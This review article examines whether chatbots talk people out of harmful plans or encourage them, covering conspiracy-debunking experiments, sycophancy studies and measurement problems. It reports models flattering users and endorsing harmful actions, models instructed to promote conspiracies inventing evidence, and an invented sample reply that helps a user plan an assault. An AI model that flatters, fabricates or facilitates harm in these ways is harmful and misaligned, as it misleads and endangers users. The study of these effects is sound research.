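# Do chatbots talk people out of harmful plans or encourage them? The evidence and how to measure the net effect

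## What counts as dissuading or encouraging someone

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI answer messages in ordinary language using large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People use them for code, homework, company and advice. Nearly a quarter of US adults use such systems for mental health support, according to survey figures cited in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026).

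A harmful plan is a firm or tentative intention to do something likely to cause serious harm to oneself or others. Some users disclose such plans to chatbots. Users disclose suicidal thoughts often enough that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published estimates of these disclosures. Other users talk about violence against someone else, or about acts that follow from a delusion or a conspiracy belief, such as confronting a supposed persecutor. Others describe risky personal decisions, such as stopping a medicine or putting their savings into one investment. The chatbot may argue against the plan, ignore it, agree with it or help with it.

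Whether chatbots prevent more of this harm than they cause depends partly on the facts and partly on how we define "dissuade" and "encourage". When researchers report that a chatbot "discouraged" violence in three quarters of their tests, they are describing what the chatbot wrote. Its replies dissuaded nobody, because the researchers wrote the test messages themselves and were not planning any violence.

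### One message, five replies

In this invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his brother emptied their mother's bank account before she died, and that the family took the brother's side. He plans to go to his brother's house on Saturday and injure him badly enough to put him in hospital. He asks the chatbot to work out when his brother will be alone. The replies that follow are also invented.

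| Possible reply | Labels |
|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal |
| "I won't help with that. You could go to prison, and the money would still be gone. Please don't go on Saturday." | Refusal and discouragement |
| "Losing her, and then having your own family side against you, sounds unbearable. Are you safe tonight? Is your brother?" | Validation of a feeling, with a question about safety |
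| "You're right. He got away with it because nobody has ever made him pay." | Validation of a belief, close to validation of the plan |
| "He'll probably be alone in the morning, once the others have gone out." | Facilitation |

A refusal declines the help the user asked for. Discouragement argues against the plan or urges safety. Validation affirms something the user said, and what it affirms matters a great deal. Facilitation is information, planning help or encouragement that makes the act easier or more likely, so "he has it coming, go" would count even without practical advice. The reply that begins "You're right" also shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

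Any of these replies might also contain a referral, meaning a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, define referral broadly, including advice to be near another person.

A bare refusal withholds one piece of help but leaves the user's plan unchanged. The user can still ask someone else or work out the answer alone. A chatbot can also discourage a user without refusing, by urging them not to act but answering the question anyway. Something like this seems to have happened when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested chatbots with messages from fictional attackers. Claude discouraged the attacker in 76% of responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals, but Greenberg's *8 Out of 10 AI Chatbots Can Assist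 in Planning Violent Attacks* gives its refusal rate as only 68%. If both percentages describe the same set of responses, at least 8% of them discouraged the attacker without refusing.

Dissuasion means that the man becomes less likely to go on Saturday because of the conversation. It does not appear in the table, and nobody can establish it by reading the reply, however good. Nepal and colleagues make the same point about referrals. Only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide go on to call it. Programmes to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to getting help but have not, on average, made them more likely to get it, and the people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it.

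Researchers also define their labels differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal to provide methods of self-harm as discouragement. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single category for setting a boundary, pushing back and referring the user elsewhere.

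### Affirming a feeling and affirming a plan

Calling the man's situation unbearable and telling him he is right are both sympathetic replies, and he might like them equally. The case for asking him sympathetically about his safety rests mostly on research with human questioners. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a review of practical and ethical issues, reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts, although many people fear that raising the subject will put the idea into someone's head. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, patients answered repeated questions about such thoughts over four weeks and did not get worse on average, though a few gave negative feedback. Neither finding concerns chatbots, but together they make it hard to argue that a chatbot should change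 the subject for safety's sake.

Chi and colleagues tried to measure the difference between comfort and agreement. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Two other language models (LLM judges) then labelled the replies for nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. "Soothe" covers comfort, such as calling a feeling understandable. "Reframe" covers offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" covers agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame.

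Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of 0.04), so a reply could be very comforting with or without agreeing. Both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Ordinary readers rated the two about equally helpful. They also caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, so there is reason to distrust user ratings as a measure of safety. However, the replies addressed everyday troubles rather than harmful plans, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected people.

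The argument that endorsement does harm rests mainly on analogy. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends supportively go over a grievance together and prolong the distress. Moore and colleagues cite models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. The man in the example already believes that his brother deserves to be hurt, and a chatbot that agrees removes one of the things that might stop him from acting on Saturday.

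### The ladder from reply to injury

Studies of chatbots and harm measure different things, and it helps to set these out as rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | In the example | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | What the chatbot writes | Scripted tests; analyses of real chat logs |
| Belief | Whether he thinks his brother deserves it | Experiments on conspiracy beliefs and on personal advice |
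| Intention | Whether he still means to go | Some of those experiments; clinical trials and crisis-line studies that ask about suicidal thoughts |
| Act | Whether he goes | A few experiments with real but minor actions; trials with follow-up |
| Injury | Whether anyone comes to harm | Death and hospital records; case reports |

Surveys can ask about any rung, but only as people remember it. Case reports often start from the injury and work backwards.

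A chatbot's reply can change what a user believes and then what they do, but a result at one of these steps is weak evidence about the next. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how replies affected beliefs and actions among 10,101 participants. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and in some conversations told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to change their beliefs or take the suggested action when the model manipulated more, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

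A chatbot's effect on people's beliefs also doesn't always predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that urged UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control group that chatted about something neutral, and they shifted attitudes too. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes but the smallest on signing.

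With so few versions to compare, a modest link could have gone unnoticed, and signing takes little effort. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who did. If harmful plans work the same way, which nobody has shown, a chatbot could lead someone to act without changing their beliefs.

Effects can extend beyond belief to behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Researchers have to measure each time whether an effect reaches behaviour.

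Psychologists have studied for decades whether people do what they intend to do, mostly with exercise and other healthy habits. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* reports that roughly half of people with a healthy intention fail to follow through on it. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it, so intentions account for about 17% of the variance in how much people exercise.

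Results are similar in experiments that change people's intentions. Psychologists often measure such changes with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that medium-to-large changes in intention produce only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. It is uncertain how far this applies to an assault or a suicide attempt, because an act in a crisis may not take repeated effort the way going to the gym does.

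### What would have happened anyway

If the man stays at home on Saturday, the chatbot may be the reason, but he may also have changed his mind overnight, called a cousin, or never fully intended to go. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with a different reply, and no one can observe it directly. The net effect of chatbots, meaning harm prevented minus harm caused across all users, therefore has a definite value only when compared with a stated alternative. For example, a chatbot might be better than having no one to talk to at two in the morning but worse than a trained crisis counsellor.

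Random assignment is the best available substitute for seeing what the same people would have done without the chatbot. If chance decides who talks to the chatbot and who does something else, the two groups will be alike on average in temperament, history and other respects, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the chatbot. The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In the health conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, participants chose between two fictional food supplements, and a control group read cards that favoured one of them. The model that was not instructed to manipulate people strengthened their existing preferences less often than the cards did, but it might have looked persuasive compared with no information at all. Researchers cannot ethically assign a suicidal person at random to a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is one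 reason why there are fewer experiments towards the top of the ladder.

Without random assignment, a study's results depend heavily on how people came to be in it. Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group for such users. Researchers can use such logs to see in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often that happens, because people whom a chatbot calmed down have no reason to join the group. This selection bias can also lead a study to understate harm. Some of the transcripts that Chu and colleagues studied were donated, and donors may withhold their worst conversations.

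A base rate is how common an outcome already is in a group. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded suicidal thoughts and later deaths. Outside psychiatric settings, about 0.3% of people with suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, usually within a follow-up of several years. Among psychiatric patients, the figure was 3.9%. A company could truthfully report that 99.7% of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts had not died by suicide years later, but roughly the same percentage would be expected without a chatbot.

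The same analysis shows why a relative risk should be reported with a base rate. An odds ratio divides one group's odds of an outcome by another's, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. McHugh and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.41 for later suicide among people with suicidal ideation compared with people without it, and 8.51 in the four studies that recorded suicide plans. Despite these high ratios, most people in the higher-risk groups did not die by suicide. About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when asked earlier, so even a chatbot that handled every disclosure perfectly would miss many people at risk.

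### Why one kind of plan is a poor guide to another

Chatbots respond differently to suicidal and violent messages, and their responses to suicidal messages also vary with severity. In the logs that Moore and colleagues read, the chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of suicidal messages but discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent ones. The samples are small (69 suicidal and 82 violent messages), but the gap is wide. Nepal and colleagues distinguish a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of killing oneself, and intent to act. In their scripted conversations, when the user changed the subject, the odds that the chatbot returned to its referral were about ten times higher after a statement of intent than after a passive wish.

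Akbulut and colleagues found that their model was most effective at changing minds about investments, less so about public policy and least about health. Success in one area did not predict success in another. In the health study, the cards that the control groups read were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference.

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. Such evidence may well change the mind of someone who believes a conspiracy theory. So even if researchers can use facts to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, the same method may not work for someone with psychosis.

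It is often unclear which outcome of a risky personal decision counts as harm. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help the man hurt his brother, but leaving a job or a marriage can be either a mistake or a way out of a bad situation. A chatbot that talks a woman out of leaving a violent husband has dissuaded her from a risky plan, but it has also left her in danger.

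## Experiments that talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them

Conspiracy theories explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Most people who believe one do nothing about it, but a theory that blames identifiable people for a crime can give a believer a reason to confront or hurt them, and so lead to a harmful plan. Conspiracy theories are also one of the few subjects on which researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against a theory. If the chatbot had argued for the theory, the researchers corrected its false claims before the participant left.

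These experiments mostly measure belief, the second rung of the ladder from reply to injury. A few reach intention.

### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Many psychologists had concluded that facts hardly move conspiracy believers, because the beliefs meet a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected a simpler explanation, that general rebuttals fail because people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence.

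In their experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who scored below 50 or whose belief was not actually a conspiracy theory. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model, which was given their reasons and rating and told to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. These conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40% talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated the same sentence again at the end.

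In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% from its starting level in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. In a second experiment with slightly different wording, the falls were 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. These are large effects for such a short conversation, though most people kept a weaker version of the belief. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

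The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that belief had returned toward its original level. About 14% of participants did not finish the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The effect was weaker among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.3 to 11.4. People in this group were probably the most likely in the sample to act on a theory.

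Costello and colleagues also checked whether the model was persuading people with false claims. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of conversations as true and one as misleading. On average, the model did not reduce belief among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme.

The second experiment measured what people intended to do. After the conversation about their theory, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory, which few had to begin with, fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

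### What the correction changed

In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the article, attached a warning to it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had told the journal about two problems. The published analysis did not screen participants as the article described, and an error in the code for merging data had added extra rows to the public dataset.

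The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 in the article's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers with complete ratings before and after the conversation, down from 2,190 in the original article. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop was still present two months later. The corrected analysis of protest intentions uses only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. The detailed figures above come from the original article, so some of them may differ slightly in the corrected data.

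Independent replication matters more here than any reanalysis of the same data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Evidence does most of the work

Besides presenting facts, a chatbot is polite and patient, responds to the person's reasons, and may seem neutral because it is a machine. To find out which of these mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

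Most changes to the experiment made little difference. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, framed the conversation as a debate, had the AI keep its answers short, or had it offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade anyone. The effect disappeared only when they told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the AI's evidence and reasoning.

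Other experiments also found that chatbots can reduce conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), with 955 participants, found that this works even when people do not think they are talking to a machine. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a chatbot on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. One tailored its facts to the person's claim and the other tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither clearly beat the other. Belief fell most among the people who denied the result most strongly, unlike in the 2024 experiments, where the people who cared most about their theory did not change the most.

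The method has also worked on theories that blame an ethnic group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Jewish civil rights organisation ADL, describes a study the organisation supported, in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced such beliefs and made people more favourable towards Jews. The second result is relevant to harm because it concerns how people feel about the supposed culprits.

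If chatbots change people's minds by presenting evidence, the method should help mainly with plans that rest on false beliefs. A man who plans to hurt his brother over stolen money may be right about the theft, and a chatbot would then have to argue against the plan itself.

### The same persuasion in reverse

Chatbots may also be able to persuade people of false theories. These have less good evidence behind them, but a chatbot can invent facts, and a person in the middle of a conversation usually cannot tell invented facts from real ones.

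Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Comparing attempts to talk committed believers out of a theory with attempts to talk committed sceptics into it would have been unfair, because the two groups differ in many ways. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They did not include a control group without persuasion, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups.

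The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it, but the effects were too similar in size to tell which was larger. Both effects also extended to theories the conversation had not covered.

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, while arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points. The instructions in both experiments explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

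One participant in the second experiment started out 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model supplied fabricated evidence, and by the end the participant was 99% confident and was writing about the need to stand up to those in power. A second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o debunked the false claims, lowered the participant's confidence to 10%.

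In the first two experiments, people on average also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, better at arguing and less adversarial than the model that argued against it. They did not see it as more biased. In the first experiment, trust in AI also rose more after talking to it than after talking to the other model. One analysis that pools all four experiments reports the opposite pattern in the ratings, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict. Still, the original result makes sense, because the participants had all chosen a theory they found somewhat plausible, so a chatbot that argued for it was partly agreeing with them.

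Everyone who had talked to the promoting model then read that it had probably given them false information, and had a correcting conversation like the one about chemicals. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

A correction therefore works well when it comes immediately from a source that openly says the first chatbot was misleading. People convinced by a chatbot at home get no such notice. Researchers know that a belief weakened by a chatbot can stay weak for two months, but they do not know how long a belief strengthened by a chatbot lasts, because they corrected it within minutes and it would be hard to justify ethically leaving it uncorrected for longer.

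### Equal averages can hide different effects

Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by an average of 12.1 when it argued against one, but large changes were more common in the second case. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. The promoting model more often produced small rises, convincing many people that there might be some truth in the theory, whereas the debunking model got a smaller number to give it up almost completely. The fourth experiment, with newer models, found the same difference.

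Suppose one chatbot raises everyone's belief in a theory by 12 points, while another raises it by 60 points in a fifth of people and has no effect on the rest, so that both have an average effect of 12 points. If people act on a theory only once they are nearly certain of it, the second chatbot is far more dangerous. On that reasoning, Costello and colleagues' finding is mildly good news, since the large changes in belief were more often away from the theory.

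But part of the difference may come from the scale. Participants started at about 55 on average, so they probably had more room for large falls than for large rises. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The sample also left out people at both ends of the scale, including committed believers. A chatbot pushing such a believer from 90 to 100 might matter more for violence than one moving a doubter from 50 to 65.

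People also differed in how easily the AI persuaded them. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was about 17 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

### What happens when the model has to stick to the truth

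The third experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o again, with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against theories worked about as well as before, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

This happened for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it raised belief by only about two thirds as much as before.

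The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, but kept each company's default safeguards.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote | Change in belief when told to debunk | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
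| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

By contrast, when the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points after they talked to it. OpenAI's earlier model had followed this kind of instruction almost every time, so a company can evidently make its models more resistant to it.

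The table also suggests that lying more does not make a chatbot more convincing. The proportion of false claims was about half as high for Claude as for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief more. The table compares only three models, but the result fits with the first two experiments, in which the promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. A safeguard that checks each claim separately would therefore miss some of the harm. It would miss even more when the user's problem is a grievance rather than a theory, because a chatbot can encourage revenge without making any factual claim.

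### Arguing about an attack that has just happened

Most of the theories in these experiments were old, so a model could draw on decades of rebuttals. In the days after an attack, however, little is known, rumours spread fast, and someone who wants revenge may be looking for a person to blame. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another run about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event.

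Half of the participants had a conversation with a Google Gemini model that argued against their theory. A quarter debated cats versus dogs with the model, and a quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information. Compared with the pet debate, the conversation about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points after the attempt on Trump's life and 7.5 after the Kirk killing. The effect sizes were 0.38 and 0.37, roughly a third to a half of those in the two main experiments of 2024. The conversation also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so it had an effect beyond that of publicly available information.

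After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than it did with older theories. It talked more about waiting for evidence and asked more questions. This can be consistent with *Just the facts*, because a chatbot can still point out that a theory lacks evidence. In 34 conversations in the Kirk study, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

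The follow-up results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman on Trump's property. Of the original believers, 270 answered questions about this event. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no difference to the answers. Participants did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

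These follow-ups are about a new event, so they test something harder than persistence, but they do not show whether people kept their revised view of the original attack.

### From a belief to a plan

The Kirk experiment is the most direct test of whether weakening a conspiracy belief also weakens support for violence. Afterward, Costello and colleagues asked participants how justified they thought their own party's supporters were in using violence, threatening the other side's leaders or frightening opponents online. The average score was about 12 out of 100 after the debunking conversation, 12 after the conversation about pets and 10 after the list of facts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

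Such conversations might still prevent violence. Most participants hardly supported it to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. The average could also hide a change in the few people who were seriously considering violence. If 2% of participants had scored 80 and the chatbot had brought all of them down to 40, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.8 points, and the researchers could not tell even two-point differences apart from chance. For the same reason, a study could miss a chatbot that had encouraged a few of the people considering violence.

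The 2024 experiments had the same problem with protest intentions. Effects on intentions were easier to see where more people were already inclined to act. In the experiment with four newer models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. They did not ask anyone to publish the post.

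After talking to a model that argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Models that promoted theories had much less effect on what people would post. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would publish a supportive post by almost nine points, just short of statistical significance, even though they had raised belief by more than 20 points.

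People's beliefs moved about equally far in both directions, but their willingness to express them publicly changed more in one direction than the other, possibly because people worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation. This difference appeared even among participants whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's position. Like the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this suggests that people's beliefs and intentions can change separately.

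Evidence about posting is weak evidence that chatbots are better at preventing harmful acts than at causing them. A man who believes that his neighbour is part of a plot can act without telling anyone first, so fear for his reputation may not hold him back.

Hostility towards an opposing group may be another step towards violence, and it can also change even when people don't change their minds. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with GPT-4.1. The study randomly assigned the chatbot to pose as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them. It measured polarisation as how much warmer people felt towards their own party than the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot posing as an opponent who agreed with them reduced polarisation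 by 5.3 points compared with one posing as a fellow supporter who agreed. A chatbot posing as a fellow supporter who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making people feel cooler towards their own party.

Participants' positions on the issue itself did not become more moderate or more extreme. The differences in warmth had gone when researchers followed up at least four weeks later, although 82% of the participants returned. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, a chatbot that gave people evidence about a specific claim had an effect that lasted two months. The studies differ in too many ways to say why one effect lasted and the other didn't. Even a brief change of feeling might be enough to stop someone with a violent plan if it came at the right time.

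### What chatbots tell people by default

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take and paid the participants, most of whom stayed to the end. None of this is true when someone at home asks a chatbot about a theory. To learn what happens then, researchers have to study how chatbots answer without special instructions.

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots, counting two modes of Grok separately, scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. The questions were ones a casually curious person might ask. Some were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true, such as one asking why the CIA killed John F. Kennedy. Two researchers coded the answers.

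The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of answers to neutral questions and 78% of answers to leading ones, so a user who already sounded convinced was slightly more likely to get a rebuttal. This is better than one might expect from systems prone to sycophancy, but each test was a single question and answer.

Responses varied widely between chatbots. Perplexity, an AI search tool, countered theories and cited reliable sources most consistently. Google's Gemini often avoided political questions with a stock reply that neither made false claims nor corrected them. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI has since removed from its menu, made jokes and often took no position. In one answer, Grok described its own debunking of the theory that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks, then listed websites that promote the theory.

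Responses also varied between theories. Chatbots firmly rejected conspiracy theories about September 11 and Barack Obama's birth certificate, but offered a range of possibilities about the Kennedy assassination. They were less consistent about claims from the 2024 election campaign, including the claim that Trump staged the attempt on his life. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies wrote their safeguards around particular well-known topics. If so, chatbots may be least reliable in the days after an attack, when even those instructed to debunk have a smaller effect.

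The two kinds of study don't establish whether chatbots do more good than harm. Chatbots counter theories about three quarters of the time, and countering a theory lowers belief by 20%, so they may do more good. *Just the facts* gives this some support, since it found that plain factual information worked without any effort to persuade. But the first figure comes from single answers and the second from three-round conversations, and the companies have replaced the models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested. Nobody has measured how the remaining quarter of answers affect belief. Some of them took no position, some avoided the question and some pointed people towards more conspiracy material.

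People also choose whether to talk to a chatbot about a theory, and they can leave. In the experiment after the Trump attempt, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with three who had talked about pets and none who had read the list of facts. Costello and colleagues counted the people who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts did not inflate their main results. Outside an experiment, more people might leave, and they might go to a chatbot that agrees with them. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were most satisfied, and most willing to have another conversation like it, when the chatbot was on their side and shared their opinion.

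## Experiments on agreement and personal advice

A chatbot can take the side of someone with a grievance, such as a man who plans to hurt his brother, or question their plans. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with them or push back, mostly in conversations about quarrels, habits and everyday choices.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies endorse something the user has done or is considering. The models answered 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which other Reddit users thought the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

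Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the writers of 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The figures for advice requests and harmful actions leave out replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. On harmful actions, the typical model took a clear side in only 1,432 replies. If each model answered all 6,560 statements, the typical model explicitly endorsed about a tenth of them. The noncommittal replies may still do harm, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

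Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. But Reddit alone does not explain why AI affirms people more often than humans do. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with paid online workers as the comparison for the Reddit conflicts. In a live experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI adviser affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

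### Quarrels with another person

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the difference in ratings, on seven-point scales, between people who received approving replies and those who received disapproving ones.

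| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which matter most here, but a single conversation still reduced willingness to make amends by about 10%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects.

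The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these effects because it included a neutral version. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, on topics the researchers chose, in which the person had done or was considering something of "questionable wisdom", such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

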